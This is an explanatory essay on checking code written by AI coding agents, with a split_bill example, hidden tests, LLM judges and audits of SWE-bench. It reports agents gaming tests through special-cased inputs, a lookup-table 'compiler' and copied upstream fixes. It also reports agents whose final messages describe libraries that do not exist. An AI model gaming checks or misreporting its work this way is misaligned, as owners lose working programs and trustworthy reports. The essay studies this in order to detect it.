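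GPT-5 passed more than half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks even though it had been instructed to stop, possibly because it had no effective way to do so. The run continued, with the system reporting failed tests, even after the agent had explained that a test was wrong. Zhong and colleagues then let agents submit a fixed phrase that flagged the task for human attention and ended the run. GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker. With this option, agents solved slightly fewer of the unaltered tasks, presumably because they sometimes gave up on a task they could have completed.

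This option is useful because some frozen tests will check for the wrong behavior, and the agent cannot correct them. The owner should therefore accept "I believe this test contradicts the request" as a legitimate result. A person can then decide whether it does.

#### A later study with newer models

In a preprint from one small laboratory, Ghosh repeated the LiveCodeBench part with three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 series. The preprint covers only short, single-function tasks.

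| Model | One-off tasks passed | All impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

No model passed a conflicting task, so all the violations were on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. The results don't show whether agents have become more or less honest since 2025, because the two studies used different models and gave the agents different tools. They also don't support the idea that stronger models commit more violations, since Opus committed them much less often than Sonnet.

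In every violation, the agent special-cased the altered input, either by writing code that treated it differently or by bending a general rule to fit it. None of these runs ended with an edited test, although editing one would have worked because the scoring used the test file as the agent had left it. In three runs across the project's studies, Sonnet did change a test temporarily, then restored it.

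Read-only tests would therefore not have stopped any of these violations from passing, because the test files were intact at the end and the agent had written the code to satisfy them. Protecting the tests assures the owner that the verdict came from the right tests, but not that the program follows the request on other inputs or that the agent tried to follow it. Hidden tests help with this. In Ghosh's study they exposed every violation, because they contained the correct value for the input that the visible test had wrong. They would not catch a special case for an input they don't use.

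Even a very secure grader can pass bad work if its tests are weak. When Houlamy and colleagues had an agent try to pass the SplitBench tasks without solving them, 64 of the 307 completed attempts passed. None used a flaw in SplitBench itself, although the researchers had forbidden attacks on the containers. In 47 of the 64, the benchmark's original tests were too weak. One test, for example, only checked that the expected number appeared somewhere in a file. At least 34 of the 180 tasks had tests that accepted work that did not solve them. An owner with limited time may gain more by improving the tests than by adding another layer of protection.

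Sonnet's violations on the same 60 one-off tasks also fell, from 22 to 1, when Ghosh added the instruction "Do not special-case tests to make them pass". Sonnet passed 28 of 30 unaltered tasks with the instruction and 29 without it. An owner who has already protected the tests can add such an instruction with almost no downside.

### Feedback without the test code

Hiding the tests also withholds useful information from the agent. If the agent has misunderstood what to do with the leftover cents in split_bill, seeing the failing test lets it correct the mistake in a minute. If the test is hidden, the agent delivers the faulty program and the owner has to explain what went wrong. SplitBench gives the agent no feedback at all, which suits a benchmark meant to measure what the agent can do, but the owner of a project wants a working program.

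However, more feedback can encourage shortcuts. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting agents submit several times and see which visible tests had failed raised the average pass rate on unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the violation rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. An agent may be more inclined to take a shortcut after several honest attempts have failed.

One compromise is to show the agent some of the tests and hide the rest, in which case a large gap between the two scores is a warning sign. Sion and April propose another, which is to hide all the verifier's tests but describe each failure. The agent receives the input, what the program did and the claim in the request that this violates. For split_bill, the message might be:

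> For a bill of 1001 cents and three people, the program returned 335, 333 and 333. The request is to divide the bill as evenly as possible.

The agent can reproduce this failure and has a reason to reread the request. It does not receive the test code, the other inputs or a proposed correction. Sion and April do not allow the verifier to suggest repairs, because it would then be helping to build the program and have a stake in its success. After each repair, the system runs the whole frozen suite again, since a correction can break something else. The system allows a limited number of rounds (three in their experiment) and reports any claims the program still violates at the end to the owner.

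Each message reveals a little of the hidden suite. An agent could respond to the example by adding a special case for 1001 cents, which would make that test pass. This is less of a problem for tests with generated inputs, because the owner can freeze several random seeds in advance and use a different one in each round. A test with a fixed input is no longer hidden once the agent has received that input, so it seems sensible to keep some of these tests for the final run and not report their failures to the agent before then.

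The agent also needs to be able to disagree, as the builder did when its objection exposed the fault in Sion and April's harness. Because the builder had no real mistakes to repair, their experiment did not show how well this kind of feedback helps an agent repair one, or how often an agent would respond by adding a special case instead.

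## Passing the tests without delivering what was asked

Frozen tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, and the owner has to infer how it behaves on all the others. How safe that inference is depends partly on how the program came to pass. This version of split_bill passes all three of the earlier tests with expected values:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    if (total_cents, people) == (1000, 3):
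        return [334, 333, 333]
    if (total_cents, people) == (1001, 3):
        return [334, 334, 333]
    return [total_cents // people] * people
```

The program contains the right answers for 1000 and 1001 cents, and drops the remainder for any other bill. For 1003 cents and three people, it returns 334 three times and loses a cent. The earlier property test would expose this program almost at once, because about 82% of the bills and group sizes the test can generate leave a remainder. But the test covers only groups of up to 20, so a program that fails only for larger groups would pass.

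An agent can build such a program one repair at a time, without planning to, if it runs visible tests, fixes whatever fails and stops when everything passes. *TestJack* (2026) objects to fixed test suites in general because they check only the behaviour their authors anticipated, while an agent adapts to the feedback it receives.

Some invented figures show how repeated attempts can make a pass weaker evidence that a program is right. Suppose that an agent's first draft is right in 70% of tasks, and that a wrong draft has a 20% chance of passing anyway. If the owner runs the tests once, 76% of the drafts pass, and 92% of those are right. Now suppose that the agent runs the tests itself and revises every failing draft until it passes. Half of these revisions correct the real fault, and the rest only satisfy the tests. Every program now passes, and 82% are right. The agent delivers more correct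 programs than before, but a program that passes is less likely to be right.

Better tests can catch many of the faulty programs that pass weaker tests, at least for small problems. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), language models made 1,964 attempts at 41 programming problems. Of these, 596 passed all the public sample tests, but 63 of those had errors in their logic. Tests written by a coding agent caught about 95% of the 63 faulty programs, compared with 81% for the strongest existing method. Sion and April also cite EvalPlus, which added tests to two popular sets of short problems and found substantially fewer solutions correct.

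### Features that work only separately

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible tests can overstate what an agent has built. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference implementation) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a specification, starter code and visible tests, which it can run as it works.

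The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the features. In the database task, for example, visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test checks all three in one query. The agent's specification states that people will use the features together, and the reference implementation passes both sets of tests, so the hidden tests should not require anything new.

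For a program c, the benchmark reports the gap

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

where s_val(c) is the proportion of visible tests that c passes and s_test(c) is the proportion of hidden tests. A program that passes all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 percentage points.

In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the visible scores barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. The gaps grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation (the paper's abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

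Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens because the interactions between features multiply faster than the features themselves. Ten features can interact in 45 pairs, and 20 features in 190. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). Features can interact in difficult ways even in a small task, and some large tasks divide neatly into parts. An owner can expect a larger gap on bigger projects but can't predict the gap for a particular project from its size. The runs used models from late 2025 and early 2026, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models may have smaller gaps.

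More time did not reliably help. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the runs, and in several settings the worst gaps grew in the later steps. The trend was clearer in an earlier version of the study, in which agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The share of tasks in which the isolated code got faster without speeding up the full workload rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

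### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap "reward hacking", which usually means raising a measure of success at the expense of its purpose. One of their cases clearly fits that usual meaning. Codex had to write a C compiler, which translates C code into processor instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and delivered a program that looks up the answer for each known input. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

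The same run had earlier produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. An owner who asks for several attempts and keeps the one with the best visible score could make the same mistake.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features separately, and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate.

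Weaker models also had larger gaps, although all the models had similar scores on the visible tests. We would expect this if the gap mostly reflects how well a model can design a large program. It doesn't rule out gaming, since a model that cannot solve a task gains more from a shortcut.

Another experiment in the study helps to separate these explanations. The researchers gave the agents extra visible tests that combined features. These tests should have shrunk the gap if an agent could build the combinations but had lacked feedback on them, and made little difference if the combinations were too difficult for it. Both seem to have happened. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task and hardly changed on several other tasks. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points. These changes are hard to interpret exactly because harder visible tests can also lower the visible score, which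 reduces the gap without improving the program.

The owner needs the hidden score, not just the gap, to decide whether to accept a program, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. If the gap arose because the agent lacked feedback, more tests of combined features may help, but an agent that lacked the ability probably needs a smaller task or a stronger model.

#### A whole category of missing tests

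Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs that developers use to check production compilers. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones.

Almost all the failures came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 used invalid programs, and the published figures imply that the compiler wrongly accepted more than two thirds of them. "Reward hacking" seems a poor description of this, since the suite used during development contained only valid programs and so never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. A tester can look for such omissions by asking, for each claim in the request, what the program should refuse to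 do.

Hidden tests only help if they can catch faults that the visible tests miss. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) calls a hidden test "reachable" if some known wrong program fails it after passing every visible test. For the special-cased split_bill, a hidden test with 1200 cents and three people adds nothing, while one with 1003 cents exposes the fault. The paper's own hidden suite caught 15 of 16 deliberately broken programs. It missed one that rearranged a list it should have left alone, because the only test for this fault used a list that was already in order.

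### A requirement that no test covered

A test suite can also leave out something the request states explicitly. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive table from Microsoft's toolkit for web pages in a different programming framework. They asked for a library, meaning code that other programs can use, with "standalone, reusable building blocks" instead of one large demonstration.

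A library like this shows nothing on the screen until another program uses it, so the 222 tests operated a demonstration page in a browser, with actions such as clicking headings and selecting rows. In one condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other two, they could run the tests while they worked, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. One of these two conditions told the agents to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal. The other omitted this instruction and also differed in some other wording. Each model did three runs per condition, for 18 runs in total.

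The researchers then checked whether each library contained row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation, and whether the demonstration page used each one.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with an unused or missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, as an aid and not the goal | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
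| Yes, as an aid and not the goal | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, with looser instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, with looser instructions | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

When the agent had access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222 of them. In the remaining run, the agent never ran the tests, and its code passed 161. But in seven of the 12 runs, at least one of the four parts was missing from the library or was there but unused. The agent had instead written the behaviour directly into the demonstration page, where no other program could use it. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although the agent's final message claimed it had built standalone components.

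The researchers disabled the parts that appeared unused and reran the relevant tests to confirm that they were. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. The same change made 12 of the 29 fail in a Claude run whose page did use the library. This is a kind of seeded fault, applied to the delivered program instead of a reference, and an owner could use it on any important part of a program.

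Ma and colleagues rightly describe the tests as honest, because a correct program passes all of them. But the tests were incomplete, because the request required reusable code and no test checked whether the code could be reused. An owner could fix this by writing the demonstration page and freezing it along with the tests, so the agent's library must work with a page the agent did not write. The researchers did something similar to score the six runs without access, none of which came with a page. They had to adapt the page to each library, because each agent had chosen its own way of connecting the pieces. If the request had specified those connections, one page would have been enough.

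The study doesn't suggest that agents should work without tests. The libraries from the runs without access to the tests were genuine but lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. Four of Claude's six runs with access got a perfect score and produced a library whose four audited parts were all in use.

It is also unclear whether the agents knew they were neglecting part of the request. One planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. But several final messages described libraries that did not exist, which might mean the agents had lost track of what they had built. The study covers one task and two models, and the researchers leave open how common this behaviour is.

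### Having a judge read the code

A reader could have found several of these problems without running anything. Anyone who opens the file can easily see the compiler's lookup table or the special-cased split_bill, and Ma and colleagues identified the unused libraries from the source code. This suggests having a language model, called a judge, read and assess the finished program.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared AI judges with hidden tests as ways to detect gaming on 154 difficult problems from LiveCodeBench. The agents could read and edit the visible tests, which made cheating easy. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and gave the judges the problem statement and the agent's final code. On problems with clear statements, GPT-5 as a judge missed none of the confirmed cases of gaming and raised one false alarm. The hidden tests added very little,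 and in three cases Claude Code passed every test, including the hidden ones, with a program that did not solve the problem in general.

This is a strong result for judges, but it rests on only 12 confirmed cases of cheating among 308 submissions. People reviewed the submissions that a judge or an automatic check had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a cheating submission that every method missed would probably have been counted as honest. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger projects, where cheating is harder to recognize than in a short contest solution.

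The hidden tests may have added little because they were a random sample of the same suite as the visible tests, so any type of input the suite neglected was missing from both. SpecBench's hidden tests were of a different kind from its visible ones and revealed large differences. The comparison shows that a judge can do better than a few more tests of the same kind, but not that it can do better than well-chosen tests.

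The judge decided whether a program was a genuine attempt, while the tests checked whether it gave the right answers. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, and human reviewers considered four of them genuine attempts that were too slow or had missed an unusual case. These four are false alarms in a study of gaming, but an owner would still want to reject them. On the clear problems, 35.2% of Claude Code's submissions and 21.4% of Codex's were genuine but incorrect. A perfect detector of gaming would have cleared all of these, but the visible tests alone rejected nearly all of them.

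#### Judging whether a program is correct

An owner could instead ask the judge whether the program does what the request describes, but this is a harder task. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team had models evaluate entire projects that other models had built from specifications. At first the evaluator often read the code without running it, and approved programs that looked plausible but were wrong. Later versions of the instructions addressed cases where the evaluator repaired the code before judging it, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or made excuses for failures.

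The strongest evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, chose among up to four candidate programs per task. With the best instructions, it picked the one that scored highest on the original project's tests in 70.4% of tasks. Some of the disagreements may be due to the tests, since tests from a finished project can require details that the specification omits. Even so, an owner could not safely use this evaluator in place of tests.

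Judges can also be unreliable about rules that a simple program could check. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), a judge gave ten out of ten to a program in which an automatic checker had found a forbidden link between two services. In 11 of 90 trials, the judge gave five or less for following the rules although the checker had found no violation. The judge may have been right in some of those trials, if it detected something that the checker could not.

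Like a tester, a judge can share the coding agent's misreading of the request. Sion and April cite research showing that language models favour their own output when evaluating it, which is a reason not to use the same model for coding and judging. The table compares how tests and a judge can help with some of the problems above.

| Problem | Tests | Judge reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| Special cases for the tested bills | Need other bills that leave a remainder | Easy to find |
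| A library that the demonstration page never uses | Need a page that the agent did not write | Easy to find, if the judge knows to look |
| Features that fail only in combination | Need to use the features together | Easy to miss in a large program |
| Invalid input that the program accepts | Need examples of invalid input | Depends on whether the judge thinks of it |

A judge seems most useful for suggesting where to look, since the owner can then check the program directly instead of relying on the judge's opinion. If the judge flags that split_bill treats 1000 cents specially, the owner can run the program with 1003 cents and three people. If it flags that a page does not use its library, the owner can disable the library and see whether anything changes.

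### Whether one check can be enough

*The Verification Horizon* claims more broadly that no single check is sufficient for coding agents. It argues that a good check should be practical to use at scale, cover what people want, and be hard for a model to exploit, and that each of the usual checks meets only two of these conditions. Tests scale well and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only part of what people want. A judge also scales and covers more, but a model can learn to exploit it. Expert reviewers cover what people want and are hard to exploit, but they cannot review enough work.

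The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, with rewards from judges that assessed code or fixed screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code because it raised their scores. This problem did not occur with a judge that assessed recordings of the page in use, with clicks and typing.

In 28.57% of attempts at three versions of SWE-bench, a model trained with tests alone passed the tests but showed signs of taking a shortcut, such as looking up the project's original fix. With a monitor that penalized this behaviour during training, the figure fell to 0.56%, and the proportion of attempts that passed without signs of a shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

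We should read these numbers with some caution because the monitor used in training also did the counting, so any shortcut it failed to recognize counted as clean. A program copied from the project's official fix may also be entirely correct. Copying is bad for a company that wants its model to learn to solve problems, but an owner who only needs a working program might not mind.

The claim is therefore more convincing for training than for accepting one piece of work. During training, a model is rewarded over a huge number of attempts for whatever satisfies the check, even where the check is wrong. An agent working on one request has far fewer chances to exploit such errors. One agent in Ma and colleagues' study ran the tests 114 times, which is a lot for a single job but very few compared with training. If the tests are hidden and the agent gets no feedback, it has no such chances, although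 it may still miss the same things as the tester.

The claim also depends on the request. The paper supports it with Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as required. An owner can still check a short function thoroughly. Once split_bill has passed the property test on thousands of inputs that the agent could not predict, a judge would add little, except perhaps by noticing that it fails for groups larger than 20.

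For a compiler or a library, one kind of check is unlikely to be enough, but adding more can mean rejecting more correct programs. Suppose the tests wrongly reject 5% of correct programs, and a judge independently does the same. If either one can block a program, the owner turns away almost 10% of the correct ones. It therefore seems better to rely only on the tests for the claims they cover and to use the judge for parts of the request that have no test. When the judge objects to something that nobody can turn into a test, a person should review the program before rejecting it.

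## When the request allows more than one right answer

Some tests reject a correct program because the tester made a mistake, such as adding up the shares wrongly. A careful tester can also write a test that rejects a correct program, if the request leaves part of the program's behaviour open and the test accepts only one answer. Anyone who writes tests from a request will meet such open points, and being more independent of the agent doesn't help a tester settle them.

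### Four kinds of open point

The requested function, split_bill, must divide a bill as evenly as possible and return each share in whole cents. The request leaves at least three questions open, for different reasons. The table adds a fourth that would arise if the owner also wrote "Nobody pays more than anybody else".

| Kind | Question | Answers that a reasonable program might give |
|---|---|---|
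| Silence | Who pays the odd cent? | The first person, the last person, or somebody chosen at random |
| Vagueness | Is a refund of 1000 cents a "bill"? | Negative shares, or an error |
| Unstated convention | What happens with no people? | An error, or an empty list |
| Contradiction | How do three people split 1000 cents? | Unequal shares, or equal shares that are not whole cents |

When a request is silent on a subject, the owner may not care what the code does. A request is vague if it contains a word that bears on the question but has an unclear boundary. For example, a refund is in some sense a bill with a negative total, and the usual way of writing split_bill in Python divides -1000 cents into shares of -333, -333 and -334. These shares satisfy all four claims from the request, although the programmer may never have thought about refunds.

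Unstated conventions are the hardest for an owner to notice. When there are no people, many programmers would expect an error because nobody is there to pay, while others would return an empty list because there are no shares. Either group may find its answer too obvious to write down.

A request may contradict itself only for some inputs. With the added sentence, a program can still satisfy the whole request for 900 cents and three people, but no program can do so for 1000 cents. Somebody then has to decide which part of the request to drop.

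The earlier property test for split_bill does not depend on the answers to the three real questions. It generates only groups of one or more people and totals of zero or more, and it ignores the order of the shares.

### Choosing one right answer and rejecting the others

These two tests look almost the same:

```python
assert list(split_bill(1000, 3)) == [334, 333, 333]
assert sorted(split_bill(1000, 3)) == [333, 333, 334]
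```

The first test requires the first person to pay the extra cent, so a program that returns 333, 333 and 334 fails, even though the request allows that answer too. The second test accepts both that program and one that charges the first person the extra cent.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of research on tests written by language models, recommends measuring this with two fractions. One is the share of permitted programs that a suite rejects, and the other is the share of faulty programs that it detects:

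RejectLegal(T) = permitted programs that fail T ÷ all permitted programs tried

DetectFault(T) = faulty programs that fail T ÷ all faulty programs tried

Suppose we try each assertion on the six wrong versions of split_bill from earlier and on three permitted programs, in which the first, second or last person pays the odd cent. Both assertions detect the same four wrong versions, but the one that fixes the order also rejects two of the three permitted programs, while the sorted one rejects none.

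The fraction of faults detected means little without the other fraction. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* points out that a test with an arbitrary expected output can reject every program. For example, a test that expected split_bill to return the word "lunch" would detect all six faults, but it would also reject every correct program.

Testers can easily overlook this kind of error because their reference implementation may share their guess. That may partly explain why researchers report it less often than weak tests. Of the 83 studies that *LLM-Based Test Oracles* reviewed, 38 reported weak or missing checks and only 11 reported checks so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. The review cautions that how often studies report a problem may not match how often it occurs.

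### Why a second reader cannot settle an open point

An independent tester keeps the agent's choices out of the tests, but knows no more than the agent about what the owner wants. Suppose 100 owners send the same request for split_bill, and that 60 of them want an error for zero people and 40 want an empty list. Neither the tester nor the agent can tell these owners apart from the request alone. The best either can do is assume every owner wants an error, which is wrong for 40 of them.

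More testers would not help. If ten of them read the request separately and vote, most will presumably choose the error, and the tests will still be wrong for 40 owners. Voting among programs reduced failures in the studies of N-version programming because the specification determined a right answer and most of the programs produced it, whereas this request does not determine one.

Independent tests also produce more false alarms at open points, as they do with misreadings. Suppose a separate tester writes a test for each of the three open points of split_bill, and the tester and the agent each pick the more popular of two answers 80% of the time. They agree on any one point with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and on all three with probability 0.68³, about 31%. An admissible program would therefore fail at least one test more than two thirds of the time. These failures do at least show that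 the points are open, which would have stayed hidden if the agent had written its own tests.

#### An experiment with and without the missing rules

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much test writers gain from knowing the rules a request leaves out. They had models write small functions from short descriptions that omitted some of the rules. A separate model then wrote tests without seeing the code. It worked from the description and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases, and in one of the two conditions it also had the full list of rules. The researchers used a broader set of hand-written tests to determine which functions were correct.

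One of their tasks is nearly identical to split_bill. The task's rules give the extra cents to the first recipients and require an error if there are no people or the total is negative. All six functions the models wrote for this task broke a rule. One returned an empty list for zero people. Tests written from the ticket alone caught three of the six, and tests written from the rules caught all of them.

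Haeri and Ghelichi call these functions buggy, which is fair if the rules describe what the owner wants. But the model that wrote the empty-list version had not been given the rule about zero people. The ticket probably allowed its function, and a tester who caught it with only the ticket had guessed the missing rule correctly.

The researchers also checked what happened when the tester could see the code, using 24 of the buggy functions:

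| What the tester knew | Code hidden | Code visible |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket only | 7 of 24 caught | 0 of 24 caught |
| Ticket and rules | 24 of 24 caught | 24 of 24 caught |

Hiding the code helped the tester who had only the ticket, which fits the earlier evidence that faulty code misleads models. But knowing the rules helped far more, and a tester who knew them did equally well when shown the code. Information about what the owner wants therefore seems to matter more than independence from the code where the request leaves a point open. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference for ordinary requests, because Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks whose tickets left out important cases.

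A tester without the rules can respond to an open point by guessing or by leaving it untested. The study compared six models as testers on the same 30 buggy and 18 correct functions. The four most capable show both responses:

| Tester | Buggy functions caught, ticket only | Correct functions rejected, ticket only | Caught, with rules | Rejected, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 77% | 67% | 100% | 0% |
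| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

From the ticket alone, GPT-5.5 caught nearly all the buggy functions but rejected more than half of the correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected no correct functions but missed half of the buggy ones. With the rules, neither model made any errors. The rules made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this result may not be stable, since it caught only 18 of the same 30 functions in the main experiment.

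Testers can also agree on a guess that has no basis in the request. One task was to convert a "positive integer" into the letters of a spreadsheet column. Three separate sets of tests written from the ticket all required an error for zero. The researchers counted these tests as wrong because their reference program returns an empty string. The tests were wrong, but the reason is that the request covers only positive integers. A test that required an empty string would also have been wrong, even though the reference program passes it.

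Asking a model to fill the gaps in the request does not solve the problem. When the researchers had a model derive the rules from the tickets, tests based on those rules caught 47% of the buggy functions and rejected no correct ones. When they told it to focus on errors and boundary cases, the tests caught every buggy function but rejected a third of the correct ones. For example, one invented rule required a Roman numeral parser to reject lowercase "iv". The model could list the questions a ticket left open, but its answers were guesses.

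### Narrow and wide tests in SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented examples of tests that reject valid solutions come from benchmarks for coding agents. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI reported that they flagged 38.3% for an underspecified problem description and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a task if any of its three reviewers raised a serious objection, so the review probably removed some sound tasks too. The final benchmark contains 500 tasks that all three of their reviewers considered fair.

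OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what those reviewers had missed. In this later audit, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked every problem they reported. They found material defects in 59.4% of the tasks:

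| Defect | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand an implementation detail that the description never states | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which demand functionality that the description never asks for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

#### A function name that nobody could know

OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in code that describe what kind of value an argument takes. For an argument `a` with the hint `str`, the user wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`.

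The developers who fixed this put part of their solution in a new function, `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name. The user's report does not mention that name. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function with that name, Python raises an error while loading the test file, and none of the tests in it run. An agent could therefore produce the right diagram and still fail.

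The report also leaves open an ordinary detail, whether the diagram should show `String` or `str`, because it says "something like". A tester working from the report would have had to notice this and accept both, but would never have thought of `get_annotation`. The equivalent for split_bill would be a test that imports a helper function called `spread_remainder`, which the owner never mentioned.

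#### Tests for two other problems

The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, the algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it missed the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. In the user's example, a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17. Zero is a solution because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17.

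The developers fixed this along with two other problems in the same function, and wrote tests for all three. Their notes on the change also mention support for composite moduli, where p is not prime. The benchmark's description covers only the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

This description is clear about what it asks for, so a more careful reader would not have done better. The tests fit a longer request, as if the owner of split_bill had tested the agent's program with a suite from a colleague who had also been asked to add tips.

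#### What the 59.4% applies to

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a capable model kept failing them. A false oracle makes correct programs fail, so tasks with false oracles are bound to be overrepresented in such a sample. The 59.4% is therefore not an estimate of the defect rate across the whole benchmark. If every other task were sound, the 82 defective ones would make up 16.4% of the 500, still more than the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as its own earlier estimate.

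The real figure could be higher, because an agent can pass a narrow test if it remembers the original solution. The hidden tests of one task in Django, a toolkit for building websites, need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that this parameter had appeared around Django 4.1, and added it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A sample of failures is a poor place to look for tests with the opposite defect, which let faulty programs pass.

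The tests also came from merged patches, not from the request. The audit is good evidence that false oracles can pass a review by three developers, but it doesn't show how many to expect in tests written from a request.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter first examined the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 for two further reviews. In one review, agents based on OpenAI's Codex model investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or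 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Both counts leave out any defects in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

The defects fell mainly into four categories, which all have equivalents for split_bill:

| OpenAI's category | What it would mean for split_bill |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests (earlier called narrow) | The tests import a helper function that the request never names |
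| Underspecified prompt (earlier called wide tests) | The tests check tips, and the request does not mention them |
| Low-coverage tests | The only test splits 900 cents among three people |
| Misleading prompt | The request asks for whole cents, and the tests expect 333.33 |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading prompt from the OpenLibrary project. The description specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the description would fail.

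In February, OpenAI called this defect a wide test, treating it as a fault in the tests. In July, it called the same defect an underspecified prompt, treating it as a fault in the request. Both names fit, because the defect is a mismatch between the test and the request. If the owner of split_bill wanted tips, the request is incomplete; otherwise, the test is wrong. Nobody can tell which by comparing the two, because neither establishes what the owner wanted.

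The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the main issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. So the benchmark contained both tests that rejected correct programs and tests that accepted incomplete ones, and making all the tests stricter would have made them reject more correct programs.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, but the highest possible rate would have been 72.6% if no program could pass the 27.4% of tasks that the more lenient review judged broken. Low coverage explains some of these passes, and a lucky guess at an unstated requirement may explain others. Some models also cheated. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June after finding that some models copied the solution from a project's history.

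### How small error rates add up

Tests written from a request contain far fewer errors than these audits might suggest. In the experiment by Sion and April, only 1.9% of the tests that a verifier wrote from the specification alone were genuine false oracles. But even a rate this low adds up over a whole suite. If each test has the same chance f of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a suite of n tests contains at least one wrong test is

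1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

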